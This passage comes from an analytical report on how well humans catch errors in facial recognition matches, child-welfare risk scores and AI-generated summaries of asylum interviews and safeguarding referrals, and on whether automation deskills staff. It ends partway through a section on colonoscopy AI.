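Two incidents suggest that rejections were sometimes mistaken. In Soho, one operator was concluding that a match was wrong because the two faces seemed to differ in age, but his colleague had already left the van and stopped the man, who turned out to be the person on the list. In Romford, operators in the van rejected a match, but officers on the street stopped the person anyway and made an arrest. Without these chance stops, nobody would have learned that the operators were wrong.

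The operators also fell short of their own standard. If they had accepted only matches that were more likely right than wrong, more than half of the people they stopped should have been on the list, but only 36 percent were.

Raising the software's similarity threshold might have helped more than the human check did. Fussey and Murray list the similarity score for each alert in Soho and Romford, where officers completed 17 stops. All six stops with a score of 0.61 or above were correct, compared with two of the 11 below it. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented nine wrong stops, but also two correct ones. This threshold is based on hindsight and only 17 stops, so it might not have worked as well at the next trial.

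A correct match was not always a good reason for a stop either. One man in Romford was the person in the photograph, but the courts had already dealt with his case and the watchlist was out of date. An operator cannot catch that error by comparing faces. In Soho, officers stopped the wrong person, then found that he was wanted for something else and arrested him, so a count of arrests would include him as a success.

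### The presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene": officers tended to approach a matched person unless something stopped them. During the last trial, the officers in the van disagreed about a match and decided to intervene whenever opinion was split. At other times, they radioed a description while still deciding. This gave them time to think and kept the person in sight, but officers tried to stop the person every time.

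In Romford, officers on the street also had handheld devices that received alerts at the same time as the van and showed possible matches below the 0.55 threshold. On at least five occasions in the last trial, the officers on the street decided themselves to intervene, and they were right twice and wrong three times. According to Fussey and Murray, operators in the van had rejected all three of the wrong matches. After one of these matches, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. He was visibly distressed.

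The Met had intended the handheld devices as an additional check. Street officers never used them to reject a match that operators in the van had accepted, but used them to act on matches the operators had rejected. If the officers had waited for the operators' decision, they would have avoided wrongly stopping three people but missed at least one correct arrest.

Officers often had almost no time to check a match. In Stratford, the street team stood so close to the cameras that a matched person reached them within seconds. In Soho, an operator whose radio and tablet had both failed chased a man across Leicester Square on foot. When officers later compared the photographs calmly, they saw that only one of the faces had moles and that the eyes were different colours.

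Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* calls the presumption a form of automation bias. The 14 wrong stops fit that definition, but officers may have had reasons other than deference to the software. An officer may doubt a match and still think a short conversation with a stranger is worth the chance of catching a wanted person. With 14 wrong stops for every eight right ones, stopping people on a match makes sense on average if missing a wanted person is at least 1.75 times as bad as stopping the wrong person, though the person stopped may weigh the two errors differently. Officers who reason this way have a high threshold for overriding the software, which is weak evidence of how well they compare faces.

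### Officers who distrusted the system

Some officers were more sceptical. In *'Assisted' facial recognition and the reinvention of suspicion and discretion in digital policing*, Fussey, Davies and Innes (2021) combined the London observations with fieldwork at South Wales Police. They found that officers' deference to the software was "largely habitual", but also described an operator in Wales who grew frustrated because his van was getting so few correct alerts. He began to trust the system less, although colleagues elsewhere in the city centre had used it to make several arrests that day.

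His doubts may have shown competence if, for example, his camera had a worse view of the crowd. Or he may have overreacted to a bad day and become readier to reject good and bad alerts alike. Disagreements in London always ended in an intervention, but those in the Welsh vans sometimes did not, so the technology does not make the presumption inevitable.

The London officers also became more willing to reject alerts. They accepted all five alerts analysed from Stratford, and all five were wrong. In Soho and Romford they rejected 16 of 37, so they filtered out at most 64 percent of the wrong alerts whose outcome is known or presumed. Unlike Swedish employment advisers, they quickly found out when they had accepted a wrong recommendation. But they got no feedback on the alerts they rejected, so experience could make them more suspicious without showing them when they had become too suspicious.

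The technology also influenced stops that no alert had prompted. Officers in Romford arrested four people after they seemed to avoid the cameras. One pulled down his hood to hide his face, and a handheld device then matched him to the watchlist. The other three were arrested for drug offences. An override log has no entry for such stops, because the software recommended nothing.

### Better software and the same officers

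Live facial recognition in London now makes far fewer mistakes. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces. The Met puts the false alert rate at 0.0003 percent, but most passers-by are not on any watchlist, so a rate per face will be tiny even for a mediocre system. The share of alerts that are false is more useful to an operator. The South East Londoner reports that this share fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025, or about one alert in 180.

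Officers may have contributed little to this improvement. According to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, the system wrongly flagged ten people, and officers spoke briefly to six of them and did not stop the other four. If officers recognised all four as wrong matches, they caught 40 percent of the errors, compared with at most about half in the trials. Ten cases are too few to tell whether officers have become better or worse at spotting errors, but there were few wrong stops mainly because there were few wrong alerts.

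Eight of the ten people were black. The Met says the imbalance is not statistically significant, but this depends on who walked past the cameras. If 40 percent of passers-by were black, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance only about once in 80 times.

An operator who accepts every alert will now be right more than 99 percent of the time, which makes it harder for officers to believe evidence that the system has made a mistake. The case of Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, suggests how this can go wrong. The system wrongly matched him as he was going home from a volunteer shift with a youth group in Croydon. Computer Weekly reports that he showed officers several identity documents, but that they held him for almost 30 minutes, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. An identity document is better evidence of who someone is than a similarity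 score, so the officers' check, which is supposed to settle whether a match is correct, failed.

Thompson challenged the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy in court, and the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* says that the court found the policy compatible with human rights law. The ruling concerned the policy's safeguards and did not measure how often officers recognise a wrong match. A July 2026 motion in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) cites more than 2,100 arrests to date and only 12 false alerts in 2025.

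The Met has also started using remote operators. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes a six-month pilot in Croydon in which they monitored cameras on lampposts. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and police made 173 arrests. The Met planned to bring such cameras to the West End by the end of 2026. Remote operators have to rely on what officers on the street tell them, though they may be under less pressure to join a chase.

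At some sites, operators have very little to do. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a trial on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests. Fussey and Murray saw something similar in Stratford, where officers waited through a ten-hour shift for a single alert. When it came, the bored control room staff suddenly became active, and the officers stopped the wrong person.

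Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li compared police trials of facial recognition in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'* summarises their conclusion that the trials produced no clear evidence of operational benefits and neglected the effects on people. Yeung and Li also note that an alert alone does not give British police the reasonable suspicion they need to detain someone. Officers may ask questions, but the person does not have to answer. The presumption to intervene therefore matters most when the person refuses, because the officer then needs a reason beyond the alert to insist.

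The trials also measured different things. In Berlin, the subjects were volunteers, whose identities researchers can know in advance, so a trial of this kind can count missed matches as well as false ones. In London, real officers dealt with real suspects, which shows how officers behave under pressure, but the rejected matches were not checked.

### A wrong match that passed several checks in Detroit

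Lack of time cannot explain mistakes in retrospective facial recognition, where police take an image from a crime scene and search an archive for similar faces. Kashmir Hill's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (New York Times, 2020) describes what happened after a thief took five watches worth $3,800 from a Detroit shop in October 2018.

Five months after the theft, an image examiner at the Michigan State Police compared a still from the shop's security video with 49 million photographs. The results included the driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a black man who lived in a Detroit suburb. The examiner sent it to the Detroit police in a report that stated in capital letters that the result was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest.

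Detectives then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor. She had not been in the shop during the theft but had watched the video, and she picked Williams. A magistrate approved an arrest warrant. In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it next to his face and told them it was not him.

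The examiner, the detectives, the contractor and the magistrate all had a chance to stop the mistake, but none of them contributed independent evidence. Software that searches 49 million photographs for a similar face tends to find someone who looks like the thief, even if the thief isn't in the database. The contractor had to choose between this lookalike and five people whom the software had not picked for their resemblance. She had seen the thief only in the video from which the police took the still. Her choice largely repeated the software's comparison, but on paper it looked like confirmation from a witness.

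Other evidence could have exposed the error. Williams later worked out that he had been driving home from work at the time of the theft and had posted a video from his car. Before arresting him, the police could have asked where he had been or checked whether anything else connected him to the shop.

The written warning did not prevent the arrest. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed, again after a facial recognition match and a photo line-up.

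In June 2024, the city settled a lawsuit that Williams had brought with the American Civil Liberties Union. Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition match, or solely on a witness's choice from a line-up that followed directly from a match. Before holding a line-up after a match, they need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The police also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to review cases since 2017 in which they had used it to obtain an arrest warrant.

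These rules address the weakness in Williams's case better than another warning would have. An officer doesn't need to be good at comparing faces to notice that the file contains only a match and a line-up. The rules still depend on supervisors and prosecutors refusing a warrant when the other evidence is weak.

### What caseworkers say about a score

In child protection, the score is usually one of several things a team discusses. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment and decided which to investigate. Randomly selected teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal from home, as in Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial.

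The teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed the case, and reached a provisional decision before opening the score. They spent about 12 minutes on an average report. Many reports were ambiguous because the person who made them had left out important details or the parents were fighting over custody.

When a very high or very low score agreed with the team's decision, the team acknowledged it and moved on. One caseworker said that a low score "sounds about right". Eiermann and colleagues did not see anyone question a score that agreed with the team.

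Caseworkers found middling scores useless. One responded to an 8 with "eh?", and another called a 12 "a very neutral number". But children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, compared with 35 percent for those with a 20, so the 8 meant removal was unlikely. The percentages were on the screen, yet the teams discussed only the score. They seem to have treated the middle of the scale as "don't know".

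The caseworkers had some excuse for this. The predicted risk varied only moderately across the middle of the scale, and a child may need a visit from a social worker even if removal is unlikely. Still, a team that understood the numbers would have given these reasons for its decision instead of dismissing the score as neutral.

Teams discussed the score most when it surprised them, usually to explain why they thought it was wrong. One caseworker guessed that a child's score would be 8. When she heard that it was 15 and that the family did not have much history, she said she would "stick with 8". Others said that the tool relied too much on the past, gave too much weight to alcohol or lacked context.

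### Competent scepticism or habit

Many of these objections were sound. The tool did not use the new report, so it could not take into account that a child's mother had just injured her, or that a family was already getting help from a social worker. Caseworkers had learned about this limitation in training, and some of their objections cited the same kind of information that had helped staff in the earlier field studies.

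Caseworkers based other objections on guesses about how the tool worked. Some expected high scores because the parents had criminal records, though the tool did not use those records. Caseworkers also speculated about how much weight the tool gave to alcohol or sexual abuse without knowing how it calculated the score. Some admitted they had not read the training materials.

The strongest evidence of habit is that caseworkers in the Douglas County teams raised these objections only when they disagreed with the score. When they agreed with a low score, they used it to reassure themselves. A low score is weak evidence if a family has no history with the county, so a competent sceptic would discount it whether or not the team wanted to close the case.

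Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. One involved possible physical abuse, and the team was unsure whether the child's cuts came from scratching. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker persuaded her colleagues to take that doubt more seriously. In the other, a child already had an open case, but a score of 20 made the team uncomfortable about closing a new report of sexual abuse. They alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed combining the two investigations. Both teams used the score sensibly, as a reason to look again at evidence they already had.

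Among reports with scores, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate. They take this as confirmation that scores rarely changed decisions, but the sample is too small to establish much. Within the margin of error, the odds of an investigation could be up to three times as high for a score of 20 as for a score of 1. Even if there were no association, this would not prove that the caseworkers were wrong, since they may have based their decisions on the danger described in the new report.

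The transcripts cover only the meetings, so they do not show which children later came to harm. In the other Colorado trial, decisions also followed the score very little, but children had fewer injuries when teams could see it. Seeing the score may have helped the Douglas County teams in a similar way, or their explanations may have led them to dismiss useful warnings. Judging by what they said in the meetings, habit seems to explain much of how they handled disagreement with the tool, though they had good reasons to distrust it in some cases.

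The recordings also showed pressure that might not appear in a case file. One team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a case "because of the score". If that worry had led the team to investigate, the file would have shown only that the team agreed with a high score.

Teams may have consulted the score more dutifully than usual because they knew they were on camera. One caseworker remarked that researchers were "watching us". Eiermann and colleagues doubt that the caseworkers censored themselves much, because the caseworkers chatted freely about their personal lives. The recordings also date from soon after the county introduced the tool, when some caseworkers still had to ask what the numbers meant.

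## Official evaluations of AI summaries in asylum and safeguarding casework

The Douglas County caseworker who decided to "stick with 8" had a number to disagree with, but a caseworker reading an AI-written summary often has nothing so definite. Suppose an asylum seeker tells an interviewer that police detained her twice, the second time after a protest, and the summary contains no false statements but mentions only the first detention. The caseworker will discover the omission only if they remember the interview or read the transcript.

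An official can question a score by comparing it with her own view of the case, which she has to form anyway. To find an omission from a summary, she has to go back to the original, and spot checks help only a little. If the decisive answer is on one page of a 50-page transcript, reading ten pages at random gives her a one-in-five chance of finding it. False statements are easier to catch, because she can check each one against the original, provided the summary includes references.

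A summary can also mislead through its wording. The Electronic Immigration Network, a British information service on immigration law, quotes a legal opinion that two tools used for asylum claims "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" rather than simply indexing the original. For example, a summary may make a claimant's hesitant answer sound certain.

With no button for rejecting a summary, there is no override rate either, so agencies have to evaluate these tools in some other way.

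### The Home Office's two tools

British asylum caseworkers rely heavily on a long interview with the claimant and on official notes about conditions in the claimant's country. The Home Office has built a tool for each. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat-style assistant that finds and summarises passages from the country notes. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 briefing by the campaign group Open Rights Group, says both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o model. All asylum caseworkers have had the policy search since July 2025 and the interview summaries since April 2026.

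Many caseworkers can check a summary against their own memory of the interview, because they conducted it. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the chief inspector of borders and immigration (Tuckett, 2026), reports a July 2025 survey in which 73 percent of caseworkers said they always or often used an "interview-decide" model, where the interviewer also decides the claim. But memories fade, and when an interviewer leaves, the colleague who takes over the case has only the documents. Tuckett found that 42 percent of caseworkers left in a year, typically after about 11 months in the job.

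### What the pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots that ran between May and December 2024. Some caseworkers used an AI tool while others in the same units worked without it, and both groups logged their cases.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
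| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Would continue using the tool | 65% | 54% |

The summaries saved caseworkers 23 minutes per transcript, or 32 percent, which implies that they spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without a summary and 49 minutes with one. In 49 minutes, they could have read all of a 50-page transcript at nearly a minute per page, or they could have skimmed the parts that the summary seemed to cover. The times came from the caseworkers' own logs, which don't show which they did.

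Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* argues that officials write summaries partly to put their own thoughts in order. If that is right, the pilot saved time partly by removing a step in which caseworkers would have noticed gaps and contradictions in the claim. The argument is plausible, but the pilot did not test it.

The survey results are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The Home Office reports that 23 percent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which is six people out of 26. Only 42 percent thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. For the policy search, it reports that 5 percent were not confident in its accuracy, but only 79 percent said they were confident. About a fifth of users therefore had some reservation about each tool, so the gap between the tools is smaller than comparing 23 percent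 with 5 percent implies. Confidence is also a poor measure of oversight, because the six users who doubted the summaries may have been the most careful readers in the pilot.

Some interviewees complained that the summary did not show where in the transcript each piece of information came from, and that this limited the time it saved. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot simple. A caseworker who doubted a statement therefore had to search the transcript to check it.

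### Specialists caught the errors before caseworkers saw them

Technical specialists read all the summaries before caseworkers saw them and removed the 9 percent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

Caseworkers in the pilot received only summaries that a specialist had already passed. This was a sensible precaution in live asylum cases, but it means that the pilot could not show how well caseworkers catch errors. The Home Office also concluded that the tool did not change the quality of decisions, because its ordinary quality checks found a similar proportion satisfactory in a sample from each group. That result might have been different if caseworkers had received the faulty summaries too.

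A few extra mistakes caused by summaries would also be hard to detect with those quality checks, because many decisions were already weak and the checking was uneven. The published evaluation does not give the sample size. Tuckett reports that in the year to March 2025, which includes both pilots, reviewers rated 51 percent of routinely sampled asylum decisions satisfactory. When senior caseworkers checked the work of the technical specialists, who carry out much of this quality control, they rated only 28 percent of it satisfactory.

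The Home Office interviewed caseworkers to find out whether they relied too much on the summaries. None of the 11 people it interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision. They may have been right, especially as the worst summaries had been removed. But a caseworker who didn't notice an omission couldn't have reported it in an interview.

### Forty-five failures out of 203

In April 2026, an MP asked about the tools' error rates, and the immigration minister repeated the pilot's figures of 9 and 23 percent in a written answer to Parliament, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026). Later that month, the Home Office put the summary tool into general use. Home Office experts checked 203 of the new summaries between April and July, and the Open Rights Group pieced together the results from ministers' letters and freedom of information requests.

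According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22 percent of 203 AI summaries, or about 45, failed a first assessment. Experts examined 56 summaries at a second stage, and 30 of those failed.

The relationship between the two stages is unclear. If the second stage re-examined mostly summaries that had failed the first, the experts may have cleared some of them, and the confirmed failure rate could be as low as 15 percent (30 out of 203). If all 30 summaries that failed the second stage had passed the first, the total would be 75 failures, or 37 percent. The Open Rights Group cites 22 and 15 percent as separate results and points out that both are higher than the pilot's 9 percent.

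It is also uncertain what counted as a failure. The Open Rights Group says the exact procedure was unclear. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, says the experts judged the failed summaries not fit for use, often because of factual errors or misrepresentations. That suggests something worse than clumsy wording, but it doesn't show how many of the errors could have changed a decision. A wrong date may have counted the same as a missing account of torture.

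The campaigners emphasise that the experts checked only about 0.3 percent of an estimated 70,000 cases. (That estimate may count summaries rather than people, since fewer than 50,000 cases were awaiting a first decision in November 2025.) The precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many items it contains, not on the share it covers. If the 203 were a random sample, the true first-stage failure rate was probably between 17 and 28 percent, well above 9 percent. A bigger problem than the small share is that the experts may have chosen the summaries in some other way or applied a stricter standard than the pilot's specialists did. The tool could also have done worse on the wider range of cases it processed after the rollout.

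### Caseworkers inherit the specialists' job

Another MP asked how the department makes sure that caseworkers do not receive inaccurate or incomplete summaries. Norris answered on 28 April that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that the department's quality checks cover whether they considered every document. He mentioned no screening of the kind used in the pilot. In live use, therefore, caseworkers do the job that specialists did in the pilot, though nobody had tested how well they could do it.

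A bad summary should do limited damage if caseworkers read every page. Even then, they may read the transcript with the summary in mind and, as Sterz and colleagues warn, notice mainly what agrees with it. Caseworkers also have to balance the rule to read everything against other demands. In Tuckett's survey, 84 percent of them said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, while 2 percent said quality. Inspectors also found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office does not permit Copilot for this work. The reading rule is therefore weak evidence of what caseworkers do when they are behind on their targets.

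Less is known about errors in the policy search. Tuckett found that its "effectiveness and reliability were varied". Of the 138 caseworkers in his survey who rated the AI tools they had used, 52 percent agreed that the tools gave accurate and relevant information and 15 percent disagreed. The question did not separate the policy search from other tools. The Home Office expects caseworkers to open the full country note as well as reading the tool's answer. New staff have the most to gain from the search because they take longest to find information in the notes, but they are least likely to know when the answer omits an important passage.

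In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing the policy search, that the system logged every question, and that caseworkers could report problems to an inbox. By August, another minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. If the department set up a similar inbox for interview summaries, it could compare the number of errors reported with the number estimated from its expert checks. This would give a rough minimum for how many errors caseworkers notice, since some will correct a mistake without reporting it.

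Outsiders have limited means of investigating further. The ICO's June decision, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), allowed the department to withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots. The results will also become outdated. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI will retire GPT-4 in January 2027, and a replacement model may make fewer errors or different ones.

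### Summaries of referrals about unsafe workers

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the UK lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Employers must refer certain staff to it, and a triage caseworker looks at each referral first. In October 2026, the DBS published a transparency record for a tool that summarises the evidence. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, by the science communicator Sam Illingworth (2026), quotes the record at length.

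When a caseworker first opens a referral from the online portal, the software attaches a PDF with the key information. She can therefore read the summary before forming her own view, whereas the Douglas County teams reached a provisional decision first. The DBS says that triage caseworkers still review the evidence and make all decisions.

Each point in the PDF has a citation to the document it came from, which the Home Office's pilot summaries lacked. The citations make false statements much easier to check, but they don't help readers find omitted facts. The DBS also runs automated checks on whether the summary follows from the passages the software retrieved. Illingworth points out that if the software never retrieved the crucial page, the summary can still pass those checks with every citation correct.

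About 16 caseworkers handle some 1,200 cases a month, or around 75 each. If triage is all they do, they have roughly two hours per case, which may be enough to read many files in full. The workload alone is no reason to assume they will rely on the summary. They could be more tempted to do so if managers later decide that the tool allows each person to handle more cases.

The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. According to Illingworth, the DBS has not published an accuracy figure. Even if the tool made no errors on the 140 real cases, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 2 percent, or some 26 referrals a month, because the plausible upper limit after *n* cases without a failure is about 3/*n*.

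The DBS is more likely to hear about a summary's mistakes when they harm the person under investigation than when they favour him. Anyone it intends to bar receives the evidence and has eight weeks to respond, so he can point out that a summary confused him with a colleague. If a summary leaves out an allegation and the caseworker closes the case, the person accused has no reason to complain, and the employer may not know that anything went wrong.

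### What nobody has measured

The DBS lists undue reliance on summaries among the tool's risks. It plans to address this through training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality checks. Illingworth objects that this amounts to telling people to rely on the tool less. That objection is a little unfair, because the quality checks could reveal missed errors if reviewers compared the original evidence with both the summary and the caseworker's decision. But the published material does not show how often caseworkers notice a bad summary.

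This missing figure matters as much as the tool's accuracy. If a share *e* of summaries are faulty and caseworkers notice a share *d* of the faulty ones, the share that go unnoticed is

*e*(1 − *d*).

At the 22 percent failure rate from the Home Office's check, 22 faulty summaries in every 1,000 summaries would go unnoticed if caseworkers caught nine in ten of the faulty ones, and 176 would if they caught two in ten. At the pilot's lower error rate of 9 percent, 72 in 1,000 would go unnoticed if caseworkers caught only two in ten. Inattentive caseworkers could therefore miss more faulty summaries with a better tool than careful caseworkers would with a poor one.

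The Home Office could have estimated *d* during its pilot by using the around 30 summaries that its specialists had set aside as faulty. It could have given these to caseworkers in a practice exercise, mixed with sound summaries and with the transcripts attached, as the researchers in California did when they deliberately showed some people wrong chatbot answers. The department could still run that exercise with the 45 or so summaries that failed in 2026.

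## Whether skill and scrutiny decline over years of use

An exercise with faulty summaries would show how many errors caseworkers catch today, but not whether they used to catch more. To prove that a tool had deskilled its caseworkers, an agency would have to test how well they decide cases unaided before the tool arrives and again years later, on files of similar difficulty. It would also need the same two tests from a comparable office without the tool, because laws, clients and workloads change over the years. If unaided accuracy fell from 75 to 65 percent in the office with the tool and from 75 to 72 percent in the other, the tool would account for about 7 of the 10 points lost.

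None of the casework studies described so far tested whether skill and scrutiny decline over years of use, so the evidence from casework is indirect. Gan and Gan, writing in September 2026, cite medicine and aviation as professions in which unaided performance has weakened under routine automation, and they propose a long-term test as future work.

Even a before-and-after test could mislead if it reported only an average. Suppose three offices test their staff before they adopt a tool and again five years later.

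| Office | Experienced staff, unaided accuracy | First-year staff, unaided accuracy | Share of staff who are experienced | Office average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80% → 70% | 65% → 65% | 50% → 50% | 72.5% → 67.5% |
| South | 80% → 80% | 65% → 55% | 50% → 50% | 72.5% → 67.5% |
| East | 80% → 80% | 65% → 65% | 50% → 17% | 72.5% → 67.5% |

North's experienced staff have lost skill. South's experienced staff have kept their skill, but newcomers there now learn less in their first year than newcomers used to. East's average skill fell only because experienced people left. Refresher practice might help North, but it would do little for East, which needs to keep its staff.

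Testing caseworkers without the system would also miss growing complacency. To detect that, an agency would have to test them repeatedly with wrong recommendations on the screen.

### Mornings with a score and afternoons without one

In one large county in the western United States, the same child-protection staff worked both with and without a risk-scoring tool. From December 2021, teams deciding which reports to investigate could see a risk score from 1 to 20 in morning meetings but not in afternoon meetings, because of a limitation in the case system. Each team had a supervisor or administrator and up to three caseworkers, and met for an hour to consider up to four reports. Staff signed up for these meetings several times a month around their other work, so a caseworker could have the score one day and not the next.

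Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports, and that its influence was concentrated in the early months and then faded. The fading is one of their weaker findings, since they give no separate estimates for early and late periods. They also report that teams consulted the score more often over time. The influence may have faded because staff had grown used to the score and learned from it, because they looked at it but didn't let it change their decisions, or because the predictions became less accurate after the pandemic.

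Another possible explanation is that caseworkers learned from the morning scores which family histories were most worrying and used that knowledge in the afternoons. This would have reduced the difference between the sessions even though the tool was influencing both. Haim and Vaithianathan doubt that staff saw enough scores during the study for this to happen.

None of these explanations implies that staff became less competent. If staff had grown complacent, their decisions should have followed the score more closely over time, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected of officials who work with a usually reliable system. If the reported fading did happen, it is mild evidence against growing deference.

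The comparison has a more basic problem. After the tool arrived, morning teams sent 48 percent of cases for investigation or assessment and afternoon teams sent 37 percent, although the average risk score was 11 in both. In the paper's simplest models, the score lowers this rate by about 4 to 6 percentage points. Mornings and afternoons must have differed in other ways, and afternoon teams saw slightly more children at both ends of the risk scale.

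Researchers would normally check how the sessions differed before anyone had the score. The paper's abstract describes such a comparison, but according to its limitations section, unreliable timestamps made it impossible. Nobody could tell which earlier meetings had taken place in the morning, so the 11-point gap may already have existed in 2020.

The missing labels also prevented a check for deskilling. In the afternoons, people who used the tool on other days worked without it. Comparing afternoon decisions from 2023 with those from 2020 would have come fairly close to the test described above, if the researchers had also had a way to tell which decisions were right.

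### Veterans and recruits at the Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County's hotline had both workers who had screened calls before the tool arrived in 2016 and workers who had never done the job without it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared the two groups using 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. Eleven veterans had each handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and at least 300 after. Sixteen recruits had started after it arrived and had each handled at least 300. The other 49 workers, mostly temporary staff, handled a quarter of the reports.

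The recruits followed the score a little more closely than the veterans. Among reports that were otherwise similar on paper, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points for veterans and 1.1 for recruits. From the bottom of the scale to the top, the increase was about 15 percentage points for veterans and 21 for recruits. Recruits also investigated less in general, by about 6 percentage points at a typical score of 13.

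Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of which children were in danger, and they say they studied patterns in decisions, not their quality, so the gap doesn't show that the recruits were worse at the job. Veterans may have investigated too many families. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the gap.

The fault that displayed wrong scores allows a better comparison. When the score on the screen was too low, veterans were 13.8 percentage points more likely to investigate than when the same score was correct, compared with 14.8 points for recruits and 14.0 for the rest. So recruits seem to have resisted misleadingly low scores about as well as veterans did, though given the margin of error, the real difference could be around 5 points either way. As in the earlier analyses of this fault, all three groups may have been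 responding to greater trouble in the affected families rather than to the error.

This is the most useful casework evidence on people who learn the job with a tool, and it is mildly reassuring. But the hotline was a good place to learn. Workers received a score only after taking the call and entering the details, so recruits still practised gathering the facts on every report. They also worked alongside veterans, who handled 41 percent of the reports. It is less clear whether recruits practised deciding what to recommend without the score. Cheng and Chouldechova say that workers made that decision after seeing it, whereas Cheng and colleagues say they wrote the recommendation first. And because the data on wrong scores end in July 2018, the recruits in that comparison had done the job for two years at most.

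### Fewer confirmed cases after a tool arrives

Wu's working paper *Routinized Deference* (2025) gives a more pessimistic account. It uses American child-protection records from 2010 to 2023 to compare counties before and after they adopted a predictive screening tool with counties that had not adopted one. After adoption, the substantiation rate (the share of investigations that confirm maltreatment) fell by about 15 percent. The number of investigations did not rise, and the average investigation took about a week longer.

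Wu attributes the falling substantiation rate to "routinized deference", in which staff under time pressure rely on the tool's recommendation and spend their effort on verification and exceptions instead of analysing cases. On this reading, the decline shows that agencies have lost analytical capacity.

The substantiation rate is a poor measure of that capacity, because it depends on which families the agency investigates as well as on how well it investigates them. Suppose a county confirms maltreatment in 20 of every 100 investigations. It then adopts a tool that prioritises families with long histories, including some whose latest allegation is minor or hard to prove, and the figure falls to 17. The investigators may be as good as before. They may not even use the tool, since agencies often have one group of staff screen reports and another investigate them.

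Wu's own results fit this explanation quite well. The rate fell only for reports from professionals such as teachers and doctors, which Wu takes as a sign that agencies were misclassifying reports. That would be a failure of screening. If investigators had lost their ability to establish what happened to a child, the rate should also have fallen for reports from neighbours and relatives, although fewer of those are confirmed in the first place, so their rate had less room to fall.

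Changes in procedure could also lower the rate. In the county with the morning scores, only formal investigations require a finding about whether maltreatment occurred. Haim and Vaithianathan report that the tool moved some low-risk cases to an informal track. If the national records count informal assessments as investigations that confirmed nothing, a county that used them more would appear to have become worse at its job.

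Longer investigations are equally ambiguous, because they could mean slower staff, harder cases or more careful work. It would help to know how the decline developed. A sudden drop when the tool arrived would suggest a change in the cases or the rules, whereas lost skill should produce a decline that deepens over several years. Confirming lost skill would still require testing staff without the tool. Agencies should investigate Wu's finding, but the evidence for deference is thin, especially as the Colorado teams that researchers observed directly seldom changed a decision because of a score.

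### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The clinics switched the software on or off according to the date, so doctors who were used to it regularly worked without it.

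In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent in the 648 colonoscopies they did with the software off. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

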